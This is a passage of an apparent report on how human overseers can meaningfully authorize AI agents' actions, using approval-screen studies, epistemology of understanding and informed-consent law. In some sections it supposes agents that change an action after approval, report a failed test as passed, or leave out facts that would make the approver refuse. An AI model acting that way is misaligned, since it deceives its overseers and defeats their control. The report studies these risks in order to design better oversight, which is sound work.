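| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.67 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 2.08 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 2.69 |
| Connected consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 3.55 |

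The likelihood ratios follow from the approval rates. If nine in ten requests are benign, the odds that a request is benign are 9 to 1 before review. A yes on the first screen raises them to 15 to 1, and a yes on the last screen raises them to 32 to 1. Reviewers with the last screen were more reluctant to approve anything, but also better at telling the two kinds of request apart. On the pooled figures, d′ rises from about 1.3 to about 1.8.

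Most of the gain came from giving people more information. The share of unsafe requests they approved fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points with the fourth, which connected the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so connecting the facts may have made no difference. It showed no benefit when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, since reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the third and fourth screens.

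The study was exploratory, and half of its requests were malicious. Real approvers rarely face so many, so they may pay less attention than these volunteers did. The last screen also depends on software that can trace where a file came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, that software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. When Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of what had accumulated over earlier steps, it detected only 16. A person who sees one step at a time is limited in the same way. In a review of 89 sources on authorization for agents, Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of a series of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

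### When an approval lapses

If the manager approves an action under a description, her approval no longer applies once the description stops fitting. This can happen when the agent changes the action after she has looked at it. Hossain and colleagues cite Wang (2026) on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise approved an action expecting one thing and got another.

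Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient. The screen takes these details from a trusted record because the agent's own summary might be wrong, and the software checks again if any of them change. A file name alone would not be enough, since report.csv could contain totals when the user looks at it and raw invoices when the agent sends it. American law has a similar rule for consent between people. In *Ashcraft v. King*, a 1991 case that the Judicial Council of California quotes, a California court held that a person may attach conditions to her consent. The consent does not protect anyone for acts that go beyond those conditions.

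An approval can also lapse when the action hasn't changed. Suppose that on Monday the manager approves the switch for Thursday, and on Wednesday the laboratory withdraws the corrosion result. By the standard agency law sets for human agents, an agent that knows of the withdrawal no longer has permission, even though the manager hasn't revoked it, because the agent can't reasonably believe she still wants the switch. Since the agent might not look for such news, the laboratory itself should be able to stop the switch.

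However, if every small change cancelled an approval, the manager would get so many repeat requests that approval fatigue might set in. The approval would be better if it named the material facts it depends on. Her approval of this dosing plan might hold until Friday, even if the delivery driver changes, as long as the corrosion result stands and the plant can return to chlorine within 48 hours.

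Sometimes nobody can tell whether a condition still holds. The software that Hossain and colleagues built reports such cases as "unknown" instead of treating them as safe or forbidden. When the researchers withheld part of the activity record, blocking every unknown case cut the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed to 76.7 percent. They suggest sending these cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. If the laboratory has not confirmed its result by Thursday morning, the manager can decide whether to wait.

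## Understanding and knowledge

An approver can list the facts her approval depends on without understanding why they matter. The manager may write that her approval holds only as long as the corrosion result stands, and still be unable to explain what a disinfectant has to do with lead. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, would say that she knows her approval depends on that result but does not understand why.

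Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, discusses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's well-known example of the gap between knowing why and understanding why. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why, and his father tells him. The boy believes it but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He seems to know why the house burned down, because on the usual analysis a person knows why p if, for some q, she knows that p because q. But according to Pritchard, only the father understands why.

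Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, explains the difference with a follow-up question from the philosopher Bradford Skow: "What does that have to do with it?" The father can answer it, for instance by describing how a frayed cable throws sparks. The boy knows only that the fire depended on the wiring in some way, which Lawler calls shallow knowledge-why.

An overseer who reads a summary is often in the boy's position. Suppose the agent tells the manager that lead levels will stay low because chloramine will not disturb the scale in the town's pipes. If this is true and she has good reason to believe it, she knows why lead levels will stay low, but she may still be unable to tell a resident what scale has to do with lead.

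### Grasping how things hang together

The philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why p, where q is the reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives them roughly as follows:

1. following someone else's explanation of why p
2. explaining p in one's own words
3. concluding from q that p is true, or probably true
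4. drawing the matching conclusion in a similar case, from q′ to p′
5. giving q as the explanation when told that p
6. giving q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may call for others as well.

In the waterworks example, let p be "lead rose in Washington's water" and q be "the scale in the pipes dissolved once the chlorine was gone". A manager who has memorized a good summary can do much of what is on the list for that case, but similar cases are harder. If a broken pump leaves her own pipes without chlorine for a month, she should consider the risk of lead (ability 4). If a neighboring town reports rising lead, she should ask whether it has changed its chlorine dose (ability 6). The town needs these abilities when something happens that the 400 pages did not cover.

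Other philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) compares several versions of this view. For Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Linda Zagzebski links it to being able to state one's reasons. A worker who sorts chicks by sex may know which are male without being able to say how she can tell, but it would be odd to say someone understands the American Civil War if he can't explain any of it. Catherine Elgin emphasizes what a person can do with a grasp of the connections, such as applying it to new cases. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

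"Grasping" is partly a metaphor, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that writers rarely explain what it involves. Stephen Grimm, in one of the clearer accounts, says that grasping a system means being able to work out how changing one part would, or would not, change the others. An examiner can at least ask questions that test this ability.

Asking the manager whether she feels she understands is a poor way to find out whether she does. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. A false explanation can also be as coherent as a true one. If the corrosion test failed and the agent reported a pass, the manager could follow the agent's account, put it in her own words and draw all the right inferences from it, and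 lead would still get into the water. However well she understands the account, she needs another way to check whether the reported test result is true.

### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

Some philosophers, called reductionists, think that understanding is simply knowledge. Sliwa defends a strong version, on which a person understands why p if and only if she knows why p. In the house fire example, the father and son hear the same words but learn different things. The father already knows about frayed cables, careless smokers and insurance fraud, so "faulty wiring" lets him rule out a cigarette or arson. The boy may learn only that nobody lit the fire on purpose. On this view, the father understands better because he knows more, and the boy understands a little. If the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is, Sliwa denies that he knows it caused the fire; he knows only that something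 the adults call "faulty wiring" did.

Two other reductionists, Kareem Khalifa and Grimm, give different accounts. Khalifa holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations and discard bad ones. Grimm's *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) argues that, as with knowledge, people can be wrong about whether they have understanding, and a lucky accident can spoil it. Defenders of understanding had denied both similarities. Grimm's later *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* develops the idea that understanding is knowledge of causes, provided that the person grasps how cause and effect are connected.

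Lawler replies that Sliwa has changed the example. Pritchard's boy knows roughly what faulty wiring is, but not how it led to this fire. Many people know that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 happened partly because the American housing bubble burst, yet they could not say how a change in one part of the market would have altered the outcome, and even experts may be unable to. So a person can have the knowledge without being able to answer such questions. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira also rejects Sliwa's view and argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

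The two sides also disagree about luck. Hills imagines a school whose history textbooks are all badly inaccurate except one, which a student happens to receive. Her book correctly states that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Hills thinks the student can understand why Stalin was evil without knowing why he was, because she could easily have received an inaccurate book. Sliwa answers that this kind of luck is common and usually harmless. A detective who notices the decisive clue only because a spider walked over it still knows who committed the murder.

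Both sides agree that the father has something his son lacks, so the dispute matters to someone designing an approval process mainly because it affects the remedy. If the manager lacks knowledge, a better briefing may be enough, but if she lacks an ability, she will usually need practice. Either way, the town could test how well she understands the proposal by describing a slightly different case and asking what she would expect to happen.

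### Understanding from a summary

Philosophers call learning something by being told it "testimony", and an agent's summary is testimony. Testimony can certainly pass on knowledge. One person can tell another that the next train leaves at 4:15, and then both know it. Philosophers dispute whether testimony can also pass on understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both sides.

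Myles Burnyeat thought that hearing someone express their understanding does not normally give the listener understanding. A teacher may explain diabetes well to students who still don't see how it works. Zagzebski adds that people have to grasp things first-hand, and Hills argues that understanding is a skill, which nobody can acquire just by being told something. But several philosophers conclude that testimony can pass on understanding when the listener already has the right concepts. For example, if someone is late for a meeting and says "traffic", the person who was waiting understands immediately. Lawler likewise argues that people can learn, by being told, at least some explanations of how a cause led to its effect.

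The second view seems better because it also explains why the teacher fails. Her students lack the background that people waiting for a colleague have. Sliwa makes the same point about two people who hear the same testimony but gain very different degrees of understanding.

How much a summary can explain therefore depends on its reader as well as its writer. The waterworks manager can probably learn much more from one page about pumps than from one page about electrochemistry. But the agent could write for her: "Chlorine has built up a crust inside the pipes that holds the lead in place, and without chlorine the crust may dissolve." She could then answer the resident's question, which she couldn't do after reading that the scale would be undisturbed.

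A clear explanation may make a bad proposal more convincing. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models. People in their study were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

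### Useful simplifications

Any summary the manager can understand in an afternoon will also be, strictly speaking, false in places. For example, the sentence about the crust treats all the town's pipes as alike, and they surely are not.

Elgin argues that understanding often survives such inaccuracies, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of her examples. A second-grader who believes that humans descended from apes is strictly speaking wrong, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child understands human evolution better than someone who thinks it never happened. Copernicus wrongly thought that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but his theory was still a great advance on Ptolemy's. Zagzebski goes further, suggesting that a falsehood can sometimes serve people better than the truth.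 The usual figure for how fast objects fall to Earth ignores the gravity of everything except the Earth, and for most purposes people understand more by using it than by struggling with the full calculation.

Critics worry that if understanding does not require truth, a person with an elaborate and consistent delusion might count as understanding the world. It would also be hard to explain why a student who gets a bad grade says that she only *thought* she understood. Pritchard points out that scientists can use simplifications without believing them. They know, for example, that the ideal gas law describes a gas that does not exist. A scientist who took the law as literally true would understand gases less well.

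Under Kvanvig's proposed compromise, a person can understand a subject despite false peripheral beliefs, but not if her central beliefs about it are false. Nobody has a good way to say which beliefs are central to a whole subject such as chemistry. But for a decision there is a fairly natural answer, close to Michael Strevens's view of idealization in science. Strevens holds that a model can safely leave out or distort whatever makes no difference to what it explains. Likewise, a summary can simplify whatever makes no difference to whether the overseer should approve or which option she should choose.

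By that standard, treating the pipes as alike may be harmless if the corrosion test covered the worst of them. "The town can reverse the change within 48 hours" is a dangerous simplification if it refers only to the dosing equipment, not the lead. A manager who knew that might refuse or insist on a trial in one district first.

She cannot apply this standard on her own, because she would have to know the full truth to see which simplifications matter. The agent can help by marking where it has simplified. Lumbroso describes a related rule for software projects, under which an agent reporting finished work must state what it did not verify. The overseer still has to check that statement, but she at least knows where to look.

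### What an approver might have to grasp

To understand an action, an approver must know what it is, the reasons for it, its consequences and the alternatives. She may also need to understand the agent's limits and her own power to refuse. Only some of this requires expertise in corrosion.

| To grasp | What the manager can judge herself | What takes corrosion expertise |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Ammonia will go into everyone's water from Thursday | Nothing |
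| Its reasons | The by-products of chlorine are too high | Whether the test shows that the pipes are safe |
| Its consequences | Who benefits, who bears the risk and how serious it is for them | How likely each outcome is, and whether the list is complete |
| The alternatives | Which of the listed options suits the town | Whether a better option is missing |
| The agent's limits | It has never changed a disinfectant before | Whether its methods suit these pipes |
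| Her power to refuse | Whether a no leaves the town with safe water | Nothing |

The right-hand column is mostly about whether the agent's claims are true and whether it has left anything out. The manager may be able to get help judging this without becoming an engineer herself. She can ask an independent engineer whether the test was suitable and what the agent has missed, such as adding orthophosphate from the first day.

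The left-hand column is harder to delegate to an expert, because expertise does not give someone the right to choose the town's risks. An expert may even fail to see how the facts bear on the choice. Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that a person can understand why something is so without grasping its implications for what to do. For example, a chemist might explain exactly how the scale dissolves without ever thinking about the families who mix infant formula with tap water.

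This division is a little too neat, because to judge how serious the risk is, the manager needs to know something about what lead does to children, and someone has to tell her. But she can learn that in a few minutes, whereas learning to evaluate a corrosion test would take longer. Patients learn what an operation may do to them in much the same way, though they may not take in everything they are told.

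### Does authorization require understanding?

There is a simple argument that a manager who does not understand a proposal cannot authorize it:

1. An authorization expresses the overseer's own decision.
2. A decision is her own only if she can weigh the reasons for and against it.
3. She can weigh reasons only if she grasps them.
4. To grasp the reasons for an action is to understand why to take it.

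If all four premises are true, a manager who cannot follow the proposal can only ratify it.

One could object that the opening premise is true only because of how this report defines authorization. A town could instead count any yes from the right official as authorization, as the law often does when determining who is bound. But then a manager who approved everything without reading it would authorize as much as one who thought carefully, and there would be little point in asking a person.

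The premise about weighing reasons draws on an idea that Hills applies to morality. *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass* explains Hills's view that someone who relies on another person's word about what is right may have access to a moral compass, but is not her own moral compass. Delegation is the obvious counterexample to the premise. A patient who cannot weigh the surgical reasons for an operation, but accepts it after weighing her reasons for trusting her surgeon, seems to have made her own decision.

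I think this objection is partly right. The patient's decision to rely on the surgeon is her own, and so is the manager's decision to rely on the agent for the corrosion chemistry. But if the manager relies on the agent for everything, she also lets it decide how much lead is worth risking for fewer by-products. People tend to find it odder to defer to others on moral questions than on technical ones, and here she would be doing both in a single approval.

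One can also doubt that weighing a reason requires grasping it, because shallow knowledge seems to be enough. To weigh a risk, the manager needs to know how likely and how bad it is, but she may not need to know what causes it. She can compare "about 40 homes may have raised lead for some months" with "everyone's water will contain fewer harmful by-products" without knowing any chemistry.

It may stop being enough when circumstances change. If she learns that infants live in half of those homes, she will know to worry more, but if the ammonia supplier delivers a different product, she won't know whether to worry more, less or the same. According to *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014), understanding why something is so includes having an explanation that one can use to form rational intentions across a range of conditions. The manager can do this when there is a change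 in who is affected, but she needs advice when the chemistry changes.

The last premise doesn't distinguish between understanding why the facts are as they are and understanding what they mean for her choice. She needs only the second to grasp the reasons for the switch. She has to understand that lead in a few homes counts against the switch, how heavily it counts, and what would make her say no, but she doesn't have to understand why chloramine dissolves scale.

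So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that authorization requires the manager to understand the choice. She can understand it while taking the chemistry on trust or having someone else check it.

### Stating what would have changed the decision

Lumbroso, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a weaker test in October 2026. Under this test, every consequential choice delegated to an agent should come with the condition that would have changed it, stated so that a third party can test it. If nobody can find such a condition in the record, a third party can't tell the decision from a rubber stamp, which Lumbroso defines as "approval invariant to content". An approver who rubber-stamps is equally likely to approve an action whatever its content, so the likelihood ratio of their approval is 1.

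A recorded reason can meet this standard to different degrees. It is *legible* if a third party can read it, as in "We recommend chloramine because by-products are too high." It is *contestable* if it also states what would overturn it, as in "We would keep chlorine if the pipe test released more than 15 parts per billion of lead." It is *verifiable* if someone can check it against what the agent actually does. Lumbroso was in much the same position as the waterworks manager when he had AI agents build a whole mobile application without being able to judge the implementation himself. He could verify the reasons about its purpose by testing whether the application did what people needed, but the technical reasons were only legible and contestable to him.

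Lumbroso proposes a "reconstruction test" for verifying a recorded condition. Someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts whether a particular change would alter the agent's choice. The tester then gives the same model the original brief and a version with the change, withholding the record both times. If, according to the record, a failed pipe test would rule out chloramine, the model should stop recommending chloramine when the brief includes a failed test, but not when the only change is the color of the dosing tanks. A wrong prediction is a reason to investigate, since the record may be misleading or the model may just be inconsistent.

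Writing a good condition is harder than it sounds. Lumbroso looked at ten that he and his collaborators had recorded in their own projects, and all ten described the consequences of a mistake instead of what would reverse the decision. "If this is wrong, the town will have to buy new pipes" has the same defect, because a reader can't tell from it what would have led the agent to recommend something else.

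The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Lumbroso presents three episodes from his own work as illustrations, with no comparison group, and grants that an experienced practitioner with a capable model might have done as well anyway. He has not yet run the reconstruction test. He also discusses criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a checked box recommending some defendants for alternatives to prison and did not have to explain whether they followed it. Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than they gave white defendants. This shows that a pattern can go unseen when nobody records reasons for individual decisions, though, as Lumbroso says, it is not evidence that requiring reasons would have made the sentences fairer.

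The test also works better for the agent than for the manager. A tester can give the agent the same brief again as if for the first time, but the manager will remember her decision and the reason she gave for it. She could also copy a condition from the agent's summary without having considered it. A tester could get a closer equivalent by planting a flawed proposal that meets her stated condition for refusal, if the town had enough decisions to hide it among.

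Even an honest and testable condition covers only what the approver thought of. The officials in Washington could have written that they would go back to chlorine if by-products failed to fall, but by-products did fall, so the condition would not have been triggered. To add a condition about lead, they would have had to understand what the chlorine was doing inside the pipes, or ask someone who did.

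## Informed consent in medicine and research

Doctors have long needed permission from people who cannot understand the medicine involved. Under the rule of *informed consent*, a patient's consent is valid only if the doctor has first told her enough about the treatment. Some courts define enough as what doctors customarily tell their patients, others as what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others as what the particular patient would want to know.

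### Three standards of disclosure

*Natanson v. Kline*, a 1960 decision of the Supreme Court of Kansas, is an early statement of the standard based on custom. Irma Natanson had lost a breast to cancer, and her surgeon sent her for cobalt radiation as a precaution. The treatment was new and powerful, and she lost skin, cartilage and bone in parts of her chest. She and her husband testified that the radiologist, John Kline, had never mentioned any danger. Kline testified that he had known he was "taking a chance". The court held that he should have told her about the dangers he knew of and ordered a new trial. But it limited the duty to what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances.

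Under this standard, patients learn only what doctors think they should learn. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it for that reason in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended a spinal operation and did not mention that about 1 percent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered that it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence defended his silence by saying that patients who hear of the risk might refuse surgery they need.

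The court doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients, given how much patients differ. It also objected that a rule based on custom would let the profession set the limits of the patient's right to choose. It held that a doctor must disclose every material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. No fixed percentage makes a risk material. In earlier cases the court listed, one doctor had to disclose a 1 percent chance of hearing loss, while another was not liable for not disclosing a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye.

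In *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma based the standard on the individual patient, holding that a risk is material if it would be likely to affect that patient's own decision. Norma Jo Scott had signed a routine consent form before surgeons removed her womb. She then developed a bladder leak that took three more operations to repair, and said she would have refused the surgery if she had known the risks.

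The difference between *Scott* and *Canterbury* matters most when a patient has to prove that the missing information would have changed her mind. Suppose a surgeon doesn't tell a singer that an operation carries a small risk to her voice, and most people would have the operation despite that risk. She loses under *Canterbury*, because a prudent person would have gone ahead, but she can win under *Scott* if the jury believes she would have refused. Four of the nine Oklahoma judges preferred the *Canterbury* test. The majority admitted that its rule might seem to leave doctors at the mercy of a patient's hindsight, but replied that careful doctors can protect themselves by telling patients the risks. Scott herself lost because the court found the original jury's instructions adequate and applied its new rule only to later cases.

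Under British law, what a doctor must disclose now depends on both what a reasonable patient would want to know and what the particular patient would. The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies large. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about exact risks. During the birth, the baby's shoulders got stuck and he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy. A caesarean section would have avoided the injury.

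McLellan said she did not mention shoulder dystocia because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small and most women, if told, would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The lower courts accepted this because other doctors would have done the same, and they looked mainly at the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was well under 1 percent. The Supreme Court looked at the 9 to 10 percent chance of shoulder dystocia itself, which is frightening and dangerous for the mother even when the baby is unharmed. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. McLellan's own evidence made the case easy to decide, since she had kept quiet about the risk because she believed that mentioning it would change her patients'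 decisions.

### Who chooses the alternatives

A doctor must also tell the patient about reasonable alternatives, so someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist saw a 39-year-old man with a history of chest pain. She did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of the inflammation they might treat. He died of a cardiac arrest four days later. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

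The court ruled against them. A doctor may leave out an alternative that she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. The court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, four of which the doctor considers reasonable. She must explain those four, with their risks and advantages, but need not mention the other six. Otherwise, the court thought, doctors would have to present treatments they believed were wrong for the patient, and would overwhelm patients with information.

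In Britain, doctors decide which risks to disclose from the patient's point of view, but decide which treatment options to mention from the profession's. A patient may therefore receive a full and honest account of four treatments and never learn that a fifth existed.

### Telling and understanding

These duties require telling the patient something, but rarely require making sure that she understands it. The D.C. Circuit said in a footnote that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has done his duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. It added that he need not give her "a short medical education".

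In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court went further and described the doctor's role as a dialogue aimed at the patient's understanding. It held that the information must be comprehensible, and that a doctor does not fulfill this role by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. But the doctor's duty is still to take reasonable care, and a patient can remain confused after the doctor has met it.

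Conversely, the Kansas court recognized that a patient who already fully appreciates the danger gives informed consent even if her doctor said nothing about it.

The legal rules on informed consent to treatment determine when a doctor must pay for an injury, and they are only indirect evidence of whether the patient made up her own mind. In Oklahoma, a patient who sues must show that her doctor failed to tell her about a material risk, that she would have refused the treatment if she had known, and that the risk then came about and injured her. She has no such claim if her doctor told her everything and she understood none of it, or if her doctor told her nothing but the risk never injured her.

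### What an agent would have to disclose

Under the standard based on custom, the waterworks agent would have to tell the manager whatever competent advisers usually tell people in her position. AI agents have no long professional tradition, so the town would have to borrow one, perhaps from consulting corrosion engineers. The doubts in *Canterbury* about whether a custom exists at all would apply more strongly to AI agents.

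Under the reasonable-person standard, the agent would have to disclose whatever a sensible waterworks manager would likely find significant, including the risk of lead in a few homes and the limits of the 48-hour rollback. The 400-page analysis may cover both, but handing it over would bombard the manager with information, which the UK Supreme Court warned against.

The personal standard also takes into account what the agent knows about this manager. If she has asked twice about a school with old pipes, the agent should tell her how the switch would affect the school, even if she never asks that exact question. An agent may be able to meet this standard more easily than a doctor, because it can record everything she has asked and every proposal she has refused. But an agent that can predict which facts would make her refuse could also leave them out. McLellan made that kind of prediction,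 and she believed she was acting in her patients' interest. An agent trained to win approvals might do the same without believing that it was acting in the manager's interest.

The exceptions to informed consent also carry over to AI agents. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient who needs urgent care, and an agent might likewise close a leaking chlorine valve if it can't reach anyone. Doctors may also withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, but both *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* forbid them to do so just because the patient might make a choice they consider wrong. An agent therefore could not leave out the lead just because it thought the manager would overreact.

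None of the standards covers a risk that the discloser does not know about and could not reasonably be expected to know about. The lead in Washington may have been such a risk.

The *McCulloch* rule would let the agent remove alternatives before the manager saw them. A cardiologist who does this can point to a body of responsible colleagues who would have done the same, but it is less clear who the agent's colleagues are. Other copies of the same model would probably agree with it, so their agreement would be very weak evidence. The manager could ask the agent to list the options it rejected, with a line on each. Reading the list would take her a few minutes, and it might include orthophosphate.

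### Autonomous authorization

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that the term "informed consent" has two meanings. One is *autonomous authorization*, in which a person intentionally gives someone permission to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The other is consent that is valid under the rules of an institution, such as a hospital or a legal system, because the right person agreed in the prescribed way.

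Either kind of consent can occur without the other. A thoughtful 15-year-old may understand an operation and want it even though the law does not let her consent. An adult may sign a form exactly as the hospital requires without understanding it. The waterworks manager's signature may satisfy all the town's rules without showing whether she decided anything. Faden and Beauchamp judge an institution's rules by how well they tend to produce autonomous authorization.

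"Substantial understanding" is meant to be a standard that people can meet. Full understanding would require grasping every relevant description of the action and its foreseeable consequences, which hardly anyone does. Substantial understanding requires grasping only the material descriptions, meaning those the person would consider important in deciding. She must also understand that she is authorizing something. A manager who knows a great deal about chloramine but clicks "OK" thinking she is dismissing a notification has not authorized the switch.

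This test handles the opacity of consent fairly well. The manager will inevitably miss some true descriptions of what she approves, but that matters only if she misses an important one. But she can't tell for herself whether she has met the test, because she doesn't know which unmentioned facts she would have considered important. The word "substantial" doesn't give an exact threshold either.

### How much research participants understand

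Many studies have tested what people understood about the clinical trials they consented to join. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined 103 of these studies, covering 135 groups of participants, in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*. They excluded studies that had tried to improve understanding, so the results more or less reflect ordinary practice. A third of the groups were in cancer trials, and group sizes ranged from 8 to 1,789 people.

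| What participants were tested on | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% |
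| The treatment may not succeed | 62.4% |
| Naming at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Participants best understood their own position, such as whether they could leave, and least understood how the trial worked. In a single group with these average scores, at most 52.1 percent could have understood everything, and possibly nobody would have. Understanding had not improved over 30 years, and it varied with factors including age, education and how ill people were.

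Misunderstanding randomization is serious because patients may think that someone chose their treatment for their benefit. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial* (2018), some patients believed that doctors had assigned them to a group after assessing their condition, even though patients and members of the public had helped design the study's materials. The manager would make a similar mistake if she thought the agent had picked chloramine to suit her town's pipes, when it had assigned the town a disinfectant at random to compare two of them.

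However, these figures partly measure memory. Some researchers tested people immediately after they gave consent, but others waited months or years, and the largest group in the analysis by Tam and colleagues answered questions roughly five years after its trial. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), did not pool its results but found that all the questionnaires except one tested recall. In the exception, people could look up the answers in the consent text. People who failed a recall test may well have understood the risks when they consented and forgotten them later.

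The 2021 review also found that results differ widely between studies. In one study, 96 percent of people understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 53.6 percent in another. A third found 85 percent among urban participants and 21 percent among rural ones. In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* (2018), a study of women in research on diabetes in pregnancy, every participant understood even randomization, the hardest item. Ordinary people can therefore understand these things, though in most trials many of them evidently don't.

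The volunteers who tested approval screens for Hossain and colleagues scored in a similar range, even though they were answering questions about requests they had just seen.

### Whether such consent is valid

If consent is valid only when a person understands the material facts, and randomization is a material fact, then on these figures about half of the participants in an average trial did not validly consent. Researchers would have been experimenting on many people without permission. Some people accept this conclusion and think researchers should test participants' understanding and turn away those who fail. Others find the conclusion too extreme and reject one of its assumptions.

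Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Does informed consent to research require comprehension?* (2003), argues that participants' comprehension is an ideal researchers should aim for, not a minimum condition of valid consent. If researchers have disclosed the facts properly and a competent adult agrees, her consent can be valid even if she has misunderstood some of them. This is close to the legal position in *Canterbury*, and it is practical because researchers control what they disclose but not what other people understand. Its drawback is that consent can be valid even when it doesn't depend on the merits of what a person agrees to. If the manager hears all the material facts, understands none of them and says yes, her approval would be valid on this view, but she would have been just as likely to approve a bad proposal.

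Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich take a middle position in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). They argue that consent requires disclosure and understanding for different reasons. A doctor who hides a relevant fact improperly controls the patient's decision, so the doctor has to disclose a good deal. The patient needs understanding because giving consent is an act of communication, but she only has to understand that she is giving permission, that she can refuse, and what she is permitting. She can therefore validly consent without understanding everything her doctor had to tell her.

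On this view, the low scores for placebo and randomization might not invalidate consent, depending on how much "what she is permitting" includes. But about a quarter of participants did not realize that they were in a study or that taking part was voluntary, and those are among the few things they would have to understand. So even this modest requirement would make a fair amount of consent invalid, unless most of the people who failed the tests had understood these things when they consented and later forgot them.

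In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill focus on how the two sides communicate rather than on what is in the listener's mind. They criticize the picture of information as a substance that doctors pour into patients. In their view, someone who asks for consent is asking another person to waive particular rights or obligations, and should communicate in a way that is intelligible to her, relevant, truthful and accurate enough, and that she can assess for herself. The 400 pages would fail this standard because the manager can't follow them, and a confident one-line recommendation would fail because she couldn't assess it. A town could apply the standard without examining the manager, by asking other people with her background to read the agent's request and say what they think it means. But even honest and clear communication sometimes fails, and the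 manager may then permit something she would otherwise have refused.

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly answering different questions. Sreenivasan asks when a researcher may go ahead, and a researcher who has explained everything carefully has a good claim to do so. Faden and Beauchamp ask whether the decision was the participant's own. An overseer's approval has to satisfy the second question, because the town asks a person to approve the switch in order to get a decision from her. She has to understand that she can refuse and what she is permitting, as Millum and Bromwich require, as well as the main things at stake. She doesn't need the equivalent of a perfect score on all 13 items.

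### "Do what you think best"

Waiver is the hardest case for the view that consent requires comprehension. A patient who needs an operation tells her surgeon, "I don't want to hear about it. Do what you think best." Most people would say that the surgeon may operate, even though the patient does not understand the risks because she chose not to hear them.

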